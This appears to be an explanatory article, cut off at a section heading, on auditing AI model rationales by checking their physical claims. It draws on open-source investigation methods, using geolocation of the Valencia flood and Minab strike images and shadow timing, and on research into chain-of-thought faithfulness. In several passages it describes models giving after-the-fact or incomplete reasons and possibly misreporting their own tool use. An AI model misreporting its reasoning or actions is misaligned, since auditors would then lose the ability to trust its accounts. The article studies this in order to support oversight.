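# Spot-checking AI explanations by verifying their physically checkable claims

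## What it means to spot-check an AI rationale

When an AI model answers a question, it usually also gives reasons, which are called its rationale. Some of these reasons are claims about things outside the model, such as what a photograph shows, where a building stands or what the weather was on a certain day. Anyone with the photograph, a map or a weather record can test them without knowing how the model works. Spot-checking a rationale means testing a sample of these claims and using the results to judge the rest. Open-source investigators, who work from publicly available photographs, maps, satellite images and records, have well-developed methods for testing individual claims about the physical world. It is less clear how much those methods can reveal about an AI model's reasons, and two answers about one press photograph show why.

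### Two rationales for one photograph

On 30 October 2024, Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press photographed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed the picture to several AI chatbots and asked each for the place, the date and the photographer. The center's account in CJR, *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), describes two of the responses in detail.

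Perplexity Pro Search began with a number plate on one of the piled-up cars: white background, black characters, part of a blue European Union band. It took the car to be Spanish. It noted stucco walls with stone or brick trim, typical of southern Europe, and the muddy brown water that had become a familiar feature of the Valencia disaster. It turned these clues into search terms, refined them over several rounds, and arrived at the right city, the right day and the right photographer. (This was the only one of ten photographs that Perplexity got right.)

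Grok's Deep Research mode cited many of the same clues, including the plate, the architecture and the flood. It also cited a person's shirt that read "Venice Beach", which it took as a clue to the location. It narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and since the other clues pointed to Europe, it answered Venice, Italy.

The shirt was really there, and it really did read "Venice Beach". A person checking Grok's statements against the photograph would have to pass that one. Yet on the face of the rationale it is the statement that sent Grok to the wrong country. Readers of a rationale tend to run together four questions that this case pulls apart:

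1. Is each claim true?
2. Do the claims support the answer?
3. Is the answer right?
4. Did the claims produce the answer?

The two models are about equal on the first question, at least judging by the visible clues. The third question is easy to answer here because the Associated Press published the picture with a place and a date.

The second takes more thought. Grok does badly on it. As CJR points out, a fact-checker would not treat a Venice Beach shirt as strong evidence about a photograph that probably comes from Europe. People wear shirts from other places. Perplexity's clues are also weaker than they look. White plates with a blue band are common across the European Union, including Italy. Stucco is common across southern Europe, and flood water is brown in most places. Together the clues suggest a flood somewhere in southern Europe, but none of them could establish the date, which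 had to come from the searches. Anyone who already knows the answer is Valencia will overestimate how strong the clues are.

Neither rationale settles the fourth question. Perplexity may have used its clues just as it described, but many news outlets had run the photograph with a clear credit, and a model might also have encountered it in training. Grok's own account of its reasoning is the only evidence that the shirt led it to Venice. That account is probably right, but Venice is the European city best known for standing in water, so the flooded street alone might have suggested it, with the shirt added afterwards as support. Blanking out the lettering and asking again would test this. This is an intervention test, in which someone changes or removes a stated reason to see whether the answer changes. The Tow Center's exercise did not include one.

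A clue can be real and still mislead a model. In 2025, Bellingcat, an investigative group, tested models on a picture of a shoreline hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right but the town wrong, according to an account reprinted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Many had relied on the Ferris wheel, which was real, and named Scheveningen, another seaside town.

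Models have since become much better at this. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) reports Bellingcat's latest round of tests, which used 52 previously unpublished photographs. The best models placed more than half of them within 25 kilometres, and several placed at least ten within one kilometre, though none was foolproof. This is progress on the third question, but not necessarily on the others. *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about location, found that leading models matched human experts at naming the place but were worse at producing reasoning that someone could audit.

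### Claims, plausibility and faithfulness

A rationale may come before or after the answer. When a model writes out its steps before answering, the steps are a chain of thought. An after-the-fact rationale is one the model writes to justify an answer it reached in some other way. A chain of thought can also be an after-the-fact rationale, since the model may in effect have settled on an answer before writing the first step.

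A claim is one statement within a rationale, small enough to be true or false by itself. Perplexity's remark about the number plate contains at least two: that the plate has a certain format, and that cars registered in Spain carry plates of that format. A reader can check the first against the photograph and the second against Spanish registration rules. Both are physically checkable, meaning someone other than the model can test them against a physical record, place, object, event or log. "The plate made me think of Spain" is also a claim, but a reader can't confirm it with a photograph or rulebook.

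The other two terms, "plausible" and "faithful", are older than chains of thought. Researchers still use the definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

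An explanation can be useful without describing how a model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to indicate which ones influenced a model's decision. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would find the content words more persuasive, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model decided. The danger is greatest when someone relies on such an explanation as a report of the model's reasons, as when a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached reasons are the ones the model used.

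Two of their guidelines apply to spot checks. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by how good an explanation seems to them, because that measures plausibility, and if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The second is that the test should not depend on right answers supplied by humans, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Grok's answer may be an example. If Grok did choose Venice because of the shirt, its rationale faithfully reports a poor inference and could easily be the more faithful of the two rationales.

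Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation would leave the answer unchanged. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor. The explanation must be complete, which means naming every critical factor but not every internal operation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. They call all four conditions jointly necessary, but also grant that soundness is not strictly required because a model can itself reason incorrectly. Soundness fits better under the second question, about support, and faithfulness under the fourth.

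Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful one will ever be found. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given task or kind of input.

### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the preceding text, then picks one. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes chain-of-thought generation as two steps. The model first draws a chain of thought c from P(c | p), the distribution over possible chains given the prompt p. It then draws the answer a from P(a | p, c).

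The second expression allows the chain to affect the answer, but it also contains p. For the flood picture, p includes the photograph, which the model can still use when it writes its answer, so anything in the photograph can affect the answer without appearing in the chain. With a search tool, the retrieved pages also become part of the input, and a single caption may be enough to change the answer. If the model gives its reasons only after answering, it draws a from P(a | p) and then a rationale r from P(r | p, a), so r cannot have helped to produce a. Whether the reasons come before or after the answer, no step compares them with the computation that produced it.

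The model also learned to write reasons from text in which people give theirs. It can therefore give the reasons a competent person would offer for "Valencia" whether or not those reasons produced its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point about an earlier kind of text generator, arguing that training it on human explanations favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

Barez and colleagues add that a model's architecture can make its written explanation incomplete. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may write out a long division while different components of the network are simultaneously recalling the result as a memorised fact, placing it in the eight times table and computing it. A single line of reasoning can describe at most one of these routes, and where several lead to the same answer, removing the one described may not change that answer. Most of the direct evidence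 for this comes from smaller models, as they acknowledge, so it is uncertain how far it applies to larger ones. Experiments on larger models have nonetheless found explanations that omit hints that changed the models' answers.

On hard problems, however, a model may need its written steps, in which case the chain is part of the computation rather than a commentary on it. Barez and colleagues accept this and conclude that faithfulness has to be judged task by task. Photo searches may be among the tasks where the chain is more faithful. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test appeared to describe the picture in words and build search queries from the description. When a chatbot does this, a clue that appears in a query has at least affected the search.

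Researchers often assume that a model's chain of thought is a true account of its computation without judging whether it is. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. It classed 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as basing a method or a safety argument on this assumption.

### The appeal of spot checks, and their gap

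Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they assess faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may give different results across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validation as an open problem. Some methods record or alter the network's internal activations, which requires access that most outsiders lack. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-grained methods of this kind often scale poorly.

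To spot-check a claim that the plate has a blue band, a checker needs only the photograph. This works even if the model is a closed commercial product or its maker has withdrawn it, and two checkers who disagree can go back to the same picture. Barez and colleagues observe that in critical domains, people's stated reasons can be cross-examined against documents and other direct evidence, but chains of thought often are not. Checking physical claims would supply some of that cross-examination. It also fits how practitioners already use these tools. Mike Caulfield, a researcher on online information, told CJR that the value of a model's reasoning lies in "a place or a clue you can go verify".

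A spot-check establishes whether a claim is true. With some expertise, the checker can also judge whether the claims support the answer, and often whether the answer is right. The fourth question, whether the model describes its own reasoning accurately, is harder to answer. Confirming a number plate shows that the model described that part of the street correctly, but doesn't test whether it also describes itself correctly. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that reason about images, stresses that testing an explanation requires systematic intervention rather than subjective assessment. Checking a claim against the photograph is less subjective than relying on a reader's impression, but it isn't an intervention, because the checker doesn't change the model or its input.

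Open-source investigators have had little reason to worry about this gap. The standard guide to their work in human rights cases is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR). It defines verification as establishing the accuracy or validity of information from the internet, and suggests starting with objectively verifiable matters, such as the weather on a specific day or the location of a building. It also tells investigators to look into a source's motives, interests and agendas, but only to learn how far these might affect the source's truthfulness. If a witness says that a bridge was down by noon and a satellite image confirms it, the investigator can use the fact without asking what made the witness mention the bridge. But a large part of auditing Grok's answer is finding out what made Grok mention the shirt.

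## How open-source investigators verify a claim

The evidence for a claim as simple as "the bridge was down by noon" can mislead in several ways. The witness may be repeating what a neighbour said, the photograph may show another bridge, or the satellite image may have been taken at three in the afternoon, too late to show whether the bridge was down by noon. Investigators need a routine that catches all of these problems. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) points out that most handbooks teach tools, and that documents such as the Berkeley Protocol have only recently set down a method.

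OHCHR's protocol divides verification into three parts: source, file and content. An investigator checks who the source is and how they would know, whether anyone has altered the file, and whether the content matches the world, then compares the results for consistency. An honest source can pass on an unaltered file with the wrong caption, so when one part holds up, investigators still need to check the others.

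### The source and the file

Investigators begin source analysis by finding out who made an item. This may not be the person who posted it. An item's provenance is its origin or earliest known appearance. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or shared it only in private messages.

*Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans* (Jarvis and Taylor, 2022) shows the usual way to look for earlier copies of a video. On 4 March 2022, Russia's defence ministry posted a video of what it called a drone strike on a Ukrainian battalion's command post. Jarvis and Taylor ran still frames through reverse image searches, which look for matching pictures online. Every copy they found was newer than the ministry's, so they concluded that the footage was very likely new.

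The claims in a model's rationale can come from different sources. A description of a number plate should come from the photograph. A statement that it rained in Valencia may come from a web page the model retrieved, which a checker can open. If the statement comes from training data, the checker usually can't trace it.

OHCHR also tells investigators to read a source's posting history, look for ties to the parties in a conflict, and give more weight to texts that date from the time of the events. These tests work poorly for models, but specificity is still a useful test because a more precise claim is easier to prove or disprove. A checker can't verify a remark like "The street feels Mediterranean." A rationale made up of such remarks can't fail a spot check, which is a reason to give it little credit for passing.

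Investigators check the file for signs of editing and read its metadata, such as the creation date, the device and sometimes the coordinates. Often little metadata remains. Baydoun writes in *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools* that by the time a war photograph reaches someone's phone, screenshots and re-uploads have probably removed the caption, timestamp and metadata. People can also edit metadata, so any that remains is not conclusive.

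For a rationale, the file is the record of the exchange: the exact prompt, the image as the model received it, the model version and the log of any tools it used. If the photograph's metadata still included GPS coordinates and the model could read them, the model may have taken the location from the coordinates and then written a rationale about rooftops. Every claim about the rooftops could then be true without explaining how the model found the location.

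### Placing a video on the map

Geolocation means working out where someone took a picture or where an event in it happened. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, southern Iran, and the girls' school next to it. Iranian media reported at least 175 deaths. President Trump blamed Iran, but according to later press reports, a preliminary US military investigation found that a US strike had probably hit the school. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* analyses two videos of the attack that Iran's foreign ministry released.

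The ministry said where the videos came from. An investigator treats the named place as a working assumption, and Baydoun recommends doing so even with captions from photo agencies, which sometimes get locations wrong. The investigator then lists what is visible and looks for it on satellite images of that place. In the first video, Bellingcat identified buildings, trees and a water tower inside the base.

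Investigators can also use these objects to work out where the camera stood. If the water tower appears directly in front of a certain roof, the camera must lie on the line through both. A second aligned pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera is where the two lines cross. Bellingcat traced sightlines on satellite images and concluded that the camera was most likely at an electricity substation southeast of the school, just over 2.5 kilometres from the base.

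The investigators could then use the camera's position to locate the explosions. The fourth explosion, 14 seconds into the video, was in the area around the school, about 200 metres behind the water tower. But another damaged building stood only about 100 metres from the school. Bellingcat acknowledged that the video could not show which of the two the missile had struck, and said that the full footage would be needed to settle it.

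The second video was filmed about two kilometres southeast of the school. Bellingcat stitched its frames into a panorama and matched the buildings. One of the three impacts in the video also appeared in footage that Iranian media had released in early March, which gave the investigators a second angle on it. Satellite images taken after the attack helped them identify the targets as a clinic and two other buildings in the base.

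A match is stronger evidence when fewer other places would also match. The Verification Handbook, a guide for journalists, describes an easy case in the Libyan town of Tiji. Satellite images showed one main road with one mosque, and the minaret, dome and a nearby wall were arranged just as in the video. Less distinctive features can still identify a place through their arrangement. For the early-March footage from Minab, Frankel (2026) reports that the Associated Press matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles, all common in towns around the world.

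Without a named town, the search is much harder. Jarvis and Taylor had only a region, which they did not fully trust. Before opening a map, they wrote a checklist from the drone footage: a river narrower than a building, running beside distinctive houses and up to a straight road, with a particular pattern of dirt tracks and few people living nearby. They mapped every river in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, asked volunteers on Twitter for help, and found the spot in the village of Starohnativka. Writing the list first is a useful precaution because an investigator who already has a candidate in mind can easily notice only the features that fit.

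They still didn't accept the rest of the ministry's caption. They argued from the angle of the projectile that the drone that filmed the strike had probably not fired the munition.

Checking a model's answer is usually like the Minab case, because the model names a place and the checker can go straight to it on a map. But checking only that place is risky. Many models wrongly placed the Noordwijk hotel in Scheveningen, which also has a Ferris wheel, so a checker who looked for a wheel there would have found one. Checking the wheel's position relative to the hotel and the dunes would have revealed the error, as would checking other Dutch resorts with Ferris wheels.

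### Telling the time from a shadow

Chronolocation means working out when someone took a picture. At Minab, Bellingcat compared the direction of shadows in the footage with the sun's position in SunCalc, a tool that simulates the sun's path for any place and date. The shadows in the first video matched a time between 10:30 and 11:30, and those in the early-March footage matched a time between 13:30 and 14:30. The second video showed one of the same impacts as the early-March footage, so there had been at least two waves of strikes. Shadows in another video, of the smouldering school, matched the time of the first wave.

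Where the direction of a shadow is hard to read, its length can help. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow on flat ground gives the tangent of h, the sun's elevation above the horizon. The elevation is related to the time of day by

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

where φ is the latitude and δ is the sun's declination, the latitude at which it stands directly overhead on that date. H is the hour angle, which measures how far the sun is from its highest point of the day (solar noon). It changes by 15° an hour.

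In an invented example, a 3.0-metre pole casts a 6.0-metre shadow at 39.5° N, the latitude of Valencia, on 30 October, when the sun's declination, δ, is about −13.9°.

1. tan h = 3.0 / 6.0 = 0.5, so h is 26.6° and sin h is 0.447.
2. sin φ sin δ = −0.153, and cos φ cos δ = 0.749.
3. cos H = (0.447 + 0.153) / 0.749 = 0.801, so H is about 37°.
4. At 15° an hour, this is about 2 hours 27 minutes from solar noon.

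The formula doesn't distinguish morning from afternoon, because the sun reaches the same height once in each. In Valencia, where solar noon falls at about 12:45 by the clock on that date, the picture was taken at about 10:20 or 15:10. The shadow's direction shows which time is right, since it points northwest in the morning, when the sun is in the southeast, and northeast in the afternoon.

A 5% error in measuring the shadow's length would move the answer by nine or ten minutes. The method is much less precise close to noon, because the same pole's shadow grows only from about 4.0 to 4.3 metres in the first hour after noon. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken* (2021) therefore recommends giving a window of time. It describes a trial on a photograph from Jerusalem, in which the method gave 09:37 and the camera had recorded 09:43. The conditions were favourable because the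 place and date were known, the ground was level, the lens caused little distortion, and the object and its shadow were roughly at right angles to the camera.

A shadow is less useful for finding the date. According to the documentation for Iconem's *Terrain Viewer*, a mapping tool, a given position of the sun generally fits two days a year, one on each side of a solstice. For 30 October, the other day is around 11 February. The tool selects the day nearer to a reference date the user has set, so its answer depends partly on the user's assumption.

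Suppose a model writes that a picture was taken in late afternoon because a pole in it casts a long shadow. A checker who confirmed only that the shadow is long would pass the claim, even though the shadow's compass direction could show that it was morning. The checker also needs to get the place and date from a source other than the model's rationale. Otherwise the calculation tests only whether the model's claims about place, date and time are consistent with each other, which they could be even if all three were false.

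### Corroboration and circular reporting

An incomplete item can still be good evidence, but its gaps affect how strongly it supports a claim. The second Minab video leaves out the northern part of the base, where the school stood, and it contains pauses, annotations and a few frames in the wrong order. Bellingcat asked the foreign ministry whether a longer version existed and received no reply before publication. Gaps in a rationale can be harder to detect than the edge of a video frame, because a list of five clues doesn't show whether a sixth affected the answer.

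Investigators also check whether an item contradicts itself. This test is hard for a liar to pass, because a long false story is difficult to keep straight. It is easier for a language model, which generates each word from all the words before it and can keep a mistaken account consistent. A contradiction in a model's rationale still shows that at least one claim is wrong, but the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that the claims are right.

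External corroboration, or support from information outside the item, is stronger if that information did not come from the item itself. Otherwise, the result is circular reporting, in which several outlets seem to confirm a story but all got it from the same place.

The Express Tribune's *New video footage links US missile to girls’ school strike in Iran* (2026) attributes its account of the footage to Bellingcat, "according to TRT", and TRT World's *Footage shows US missile hitting near Iranian elementary school* also attributes it to Bellingcat. These two reports and Bellingcat's own therefore rest on one investigation, which the attributions make easy to trace. In the Ukrainian case, Jarvis and Taylor found that only Russian outlets and forums had covered the strike that day, often in the defence ministry's exact words, which is a common sign of copying.

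Copies of a report add no evidence that it is true. Suppose outlets A and B each have a one in ten chance of publishing a certain false story. The probability that both publish it is the probability that A does, multiplied by the probability that B does given that A has. If they investigate separately and their mistakes are unrelated, this is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. If B reprints whatever A publishes, it is 0.1 × 1, which is still one in ten.

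Checks can also be only partly independent. The Associated Press and NPR (2026) each matched the early-March footage to the site in Minab, but NPR mentions that Bellingcat had located the video first, so NPR's staff may have known where to look. Because everyone examined the same video, the two matches are not separate checks on whether it is genuine. Satellite images from the company Planet, which NPR had reported on earlier, are better evidence of that because they came from a separate camera under separate control. The images suggested that several buildings, including the clinic, had been hit.

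A model with a search tool can easily cite several sources that all repeat the same original. Many outlets ran the Valencia photograph with its Associated Press credit, so a rationale that cites five of them still relies on one caption. Asking the same model again doesn't provide independent confirmation, and asking a different model may not either, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. The same concern applies when an AI model does the checking.

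### Recording the search

OHCHR asks investigators to document their research question, their search terms, the search engines they used and the path that led to each relevant item. They should also separate what they know from what they assume and what they don't know. They don't need to keep every search result, since that would take a lot of work and have little value as evidence. Their final reports should describe material gaps and include contrary evidence.

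Investigators record their searches so that other people can repeat the work. A failed search is also informative only if someone records it. Jarvis and Taylor laid a grid over the area they had to cover and recommend drawing a line through each square after searching it, because otherwise nobody can tell a square with no match from one that hasn't been searched. Records also discourage selective reporting. An investigator who tests twenty clues and publishes only the four that fit can make a poor identification look convincing.

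Each claim also needs its own verdict. Iranian media released pictures of missile fragments that they said came from the school. Bellingcat identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a US-made cruise missile, and the *New York Times* supported this by matching a contract number on one of them. But Bellingcat could not verify where they were found. "Tomahawk fragments from the school" therefore combines a confirmed claim with an unverified one, and a single verdict would hide the difference.

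For each claim in a rationale, the checker should log the exact words, the record consulted and the result (confirmed, contradicted or undetermined). The log should also give the reason for an undetermined result, since a blurred image and a lack of time have different remedies. Undetermined claims have to stay in the count. If a checker confirms six claims out of ten, contradicts one and can't settle three, leaving out the undetermined claims raises the share confirmed from 60% to 86%. These claims may also be the most likely to be false, if they are hard to settle because no record supports them.

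### Where the analogy fails

Where a human witness was during an event limits what they could know about it. When Baydoun wanted pictures of white phosphorus in Lebanon, he searched a photo agency's archive for "Lebanon, Israel, smoke", because a photographer several kilometres away can't always identify a munition, and an agency won't put in a caption what its photographer couldn't establish. Investigators can also test a witness's account by asking whether someone in that position could have seen what the witness describes.

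A model was not at the scene. It has its input, any pages it has retrieved and whatever it learned in training, and it can write "white phosphorus" as easily as "smoke". Its input can partly substitute for being there. If a model correctly describes an unusual detail in an unpublished photograph, it almost certainly got the detail from the photograph, but this applies only to what the photograph shows.

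A posting history is also less informative for a model than for a person. Someone who has posted pictures of the streets of Minab for years is probably in a position to know what happened there. A model's past answers show how often it has been right about similar questions, but not whether it had access to the facts this time. For example, it may have located a hundred seaside hotels by their architecture and the next one by a caption it found online.

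The remaining difference is that an auditor of a rationale needs to know why the model mentioned a detail, and, as with Grok's shirt, confirming the detail does not reveal the reason. Bellingcat could confirm the buildings and strikes in the foreign ministry's second video without learning why the ministry released that part of the attack. But an auditor can give a model the same photograph in a new session with one clue removed, while an investigator can't make a witness forget an event and see it again with one detail changed.

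## Which claims in a rationale can be checked

Before anyone can check a model's clue, or remove it and ask again, they have to decide what the model has claimed. Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a country road from the morning of 14 May 2026, and the model answers that the road is near Maribor, in Slovenia. It gives this (invented) rationale:

> A short white post with a black cap and a vertical reflector stands beside the road. Posts like this are common in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. If the blurred sign is in Slovene, this is probably Slovenia rather than Austria. It rained here that morning, which would explain the wet road. I ran a reverse image search and found no earlier copy. The post made me think of this region. It is a lovely stretch of road.

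The clue about the posts is *GeoRC*'s example of how a good chain of reasoning about location pairs something visible with the places where it occurs. Like Perplexity's remark about the number plate, the clue combines two claims.

### Splitting the text

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method in which a language model splits text into claims in stages. The model first discards anything nobody could verify, such as the remark that the road is lovely. It then uses the context to settle the meaning of ambiguous words. Finally, it writes out claims that make sense alone, putting any words it inferred in brackets.

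"It rained here that morning" would become "It rained near Maribor on the morning of 14 May 2026." Without the place and date, a checker wouldn't know which weather record to open. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a claim that headaches are a common side effect of "this treatment". But in the road example, "here" refers to the place the model gave as its answer. If the road is actually in Austria, a checker who confirms the rain near Maribor has confirmed the weather in the wrong place.

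A claim can also look complete when it is missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and wrongly call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose writing the fullest possible version of a claim, checking both versions, and treating the missing context as important if the verdict changes.

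Carelessly splitting a sentence into separate claims can drop its conditions. The claim in the sentence about the sign is only that a Slovene sign would favour Slovenia over Austria. A careless split would turn this into "The sign is in Slovene" and "This is probably Slovenia." If the sign turned out to be in German, the checker would record an error that the model hadn't made, and the original claim would go unchecked.

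Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) had a model split a sentence telling a patient that the doctors might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. The resulting claims included "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", which the original never asserted, and a recommendation to see a specialist without the condition. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that generic splitting also often weakens hedges and attributions, turning "may be" into "is" or a statement someone reported into a plain fact.

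Setting aside opinion and advice also takes care. Huang and colleagues reasonably class "I spoke with your doctor" as unverifiable, because they check claims against medical literature. "I ran a reverse image search" has the same form, but an auditor could check it against a log of the model's tool use. A tool built for checking medical facts would therefore discard some of the claims an auditor most wants to check. An apparent opinion can also imply a factual claim. "The black cap is a dead giveaway," for example, implies that few other countries use such posts.

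### How the split changes the score

The usual method of scoring long answers goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model breaks each sentence into small claims, and the score is the percentage that a source such as Wikipedia supports (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*). Wanner and colleagues split the same machine-written biographies into claims in several ways and got different scores. The finest split produced an average of 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and the coarsest produced 20.0.

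The method used to split an answer into claims can greatly change its score. Huang and colleagues split the same 300 medical answers with three methods and had GPT-4o check the claims from its own knowledge. The answers scored 32% with FActScore's method, 70% with the team's own method and 82% with VeriScore's. When they checked the claims against the doctors' original replies instead, the scores ranged only from 81% to 94%. In three answers that they examined by hand, only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 9 of VeriScore's 10. But VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers, so its high score partly reflects how much it left out.

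Biographies cause fewer problems. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three newer methods on 157 biographies. With the paper's main model, all three tracked human scores about equally well (correlations of 0.88 to 0.89). Careful splitting can also be quite accurate. A manual check of 410 claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated its source and 13 that needed more context. A photograph rationale, with its conditions and guesses, is probably more like the medical answers.

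Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that a claim about California banning plastic bags could be split so finely that "California exists" becomes one of the claims. In the road example, the first sentence could yield five claims: there is a post beside the road, it is short, it is white, it has a black cap, and it has a vertical reflector. If the cap is really red, the sentence scores 80% when split and zero when left whole. A reader can't tell from either score that the model got wrong one of the details that tie the post to Austria and the former Yugoslavia.

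As a compromise, Liu and colleagues keep a core statement together with its qualifiers, which preserves the context, but score each part separately. If the year were wrong in the claim that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments, the claim would lose one of three points and the checker would mark the year as the error. Every part counts equally, however, so an auditor still has to judge which parts matter to the answer.

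### Six types of claim

Some checking systems already sort claims by the evidence they need. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) separates claims that a source text can settle directly from claims that require reasoning. It averaged 74.6% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 67.2% when it treated every claim as directly checkable and 72.6% when it treated every claim as an inference.

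The claims in a rationale need a finer division because some are about the model itself. An observation claim is about what the input contains, a regularity claim is about what is generally true of the world, and an event claim is about a particular time and place. An action claim is about something the model did. An inference claim is that one thing follows from another, and an influence claim is that a given fact led the model to its answer.

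| Type | Example | What would settle it | What a failure would show | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | "There is a short white post with a black cap" | The photograph, at the resolution the model received | The model misread or invented a detail | A few dark pixels that could be a cap or a shadow |
| Regularity | "Posts like this are common in Austria and the former Yugoslavia" | Road standards, or street-level images from many places | A mistaken belief that could affect other answers | A post that is also common elsewhere |
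| Event | "It rained near Maribor that morning" | Weather-station or radar records | A guess or a bad source | A local shower that the nearest station missed |
| Action | "I ran a reverse image search" | The log of the model's tool use | The model misreported its own work | A search that ran but returned an error |
| Inference | "If the sign is in Slovene, this is probably Slovenia rather than Austria" | Background facts and a judgement about what follows from them | Poor reasoning, possibly from true facts | Bilingual signs in southern Austria |
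| Influence | "The post is what made me think of this region" | No outside record; an intervention test can give evidence | The model misreported its reasons | Two clues, either of which would have been enough |

One sentence can contain several types of claim. "It rained here that morning, which would explain the wet road" combines an event claim (it rained), an observation claim (the road is wet) and an inference claim (the rain would explain the wet road).

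A single word in a regularity claim can change how much work it takes to check. Street-level images from a few regions would be enough to confirm that such posts are common in Austria, but confirming that they occur *only* in Austria and the former Yugoslavia would require ruling out every other country. A model needs the stronger claim to exclude other places, and *GeoRC* found that models often treat a widespread feature as if it belonged to one country.

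Inference claims call for judgement even when all the facts are available. Parts of Carinthia, in southern Austria, have place-name signs in both German and Slovene, so a Slovene sign doesn't prove that a road is in Slovenia. But Slovene signs are normal across Slovenia and confined to a small part of Austria, so it is reasonable to infer that the road is probably, though not certainly, in Slovenia.

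Failed observations and failed inferences have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) describes a perceptual failure, when a model misses the relevant detail in an image, and a process failure, when it picks up the detail but gives an answer that doesn't follow from it. A sharper image might help a model that misread a sign, but not one that read the sign correctly and drew the wrong conclusion.

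### What makes a claim checkable in practice

A claim's type indicates where to look for evidence. Whether a checker can settle the claim also depends on its wording, the available records and the checker's time.

Vague wording is a common obstacle. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), who studied how closely models' written reasoning matches their visual input, used software to compare each step with video and other images. The software could not verify 14.2% of the steps on average. Of these, 42% were too abstract and 18% had unclear references, so vagueness accounted for about three-fifths of the problem. In another 31%, something blocked the view of the relevant object. (The eight models, which included GPT-4o, were older ones.)

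A claim needs only enough detail for the checker to find the right record. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "the court" is clear enough in a claim that the court halted the Florida recount and secured Bush's presidency, since only one court fits that description.

The record also has to be available. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks clinical text against a patient's health records and labels each claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. If a new patient's earlier records have not reached the hospital, the system will label much of the text Not Addressed, even when the patient and doctors know it is true. In the road example, a weather station's archive will probably outlast the blurred sign, which a road crew could replace next month.

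Checkers differ in which records they can access. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers, who preferred primary sources such as court documents and official data. When they could not get the information themselves, some asked officials or academics. One Polish fact-checker avoided paid recognition tools so that readers could repeat the checks. By that standard, a claim is less checkable if settling it requires an expensive satellite image rather than a free map, even if both records exist.

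Whether someone can check a claim also depends on how much time they have. A lawyer preparing a trial may be able to spend a week in a municipal archive to learn when a town installed its posts, but a journalist with an hour to publish can't. Forecasts are different because nobody can check today what will happen to a patient over the next two years.

Finally, people have to agree on what would make the claim false. Two recent methods for checking SOAP notes (structured summaries of medical visits) have opposite rules about inferences. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) instructs the checker to reject a clinical inference that goes beyond the conversation, even if it is plausible. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) accepts a medically reasonable inference, including a diagnosis that the doctor never named. If a patient describes burning and frequent urination,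 and the note records a urinary tract infection that nobody mentioned, the note could fail under the first method and pass under the second, even when everyone agrees on what was said. An auditor should choose the rule before seeing the results.

Some claims are easier to check than others. Anyone with the road photograph can look for the black cap in a minute. Checking the claim about rain requires a public archive, and checking the claim about the reverse image search requires a log that the developer may not share. To check the post's influence, the auditor needs to be able to run the model again.

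### False, unsupported and uncheckable

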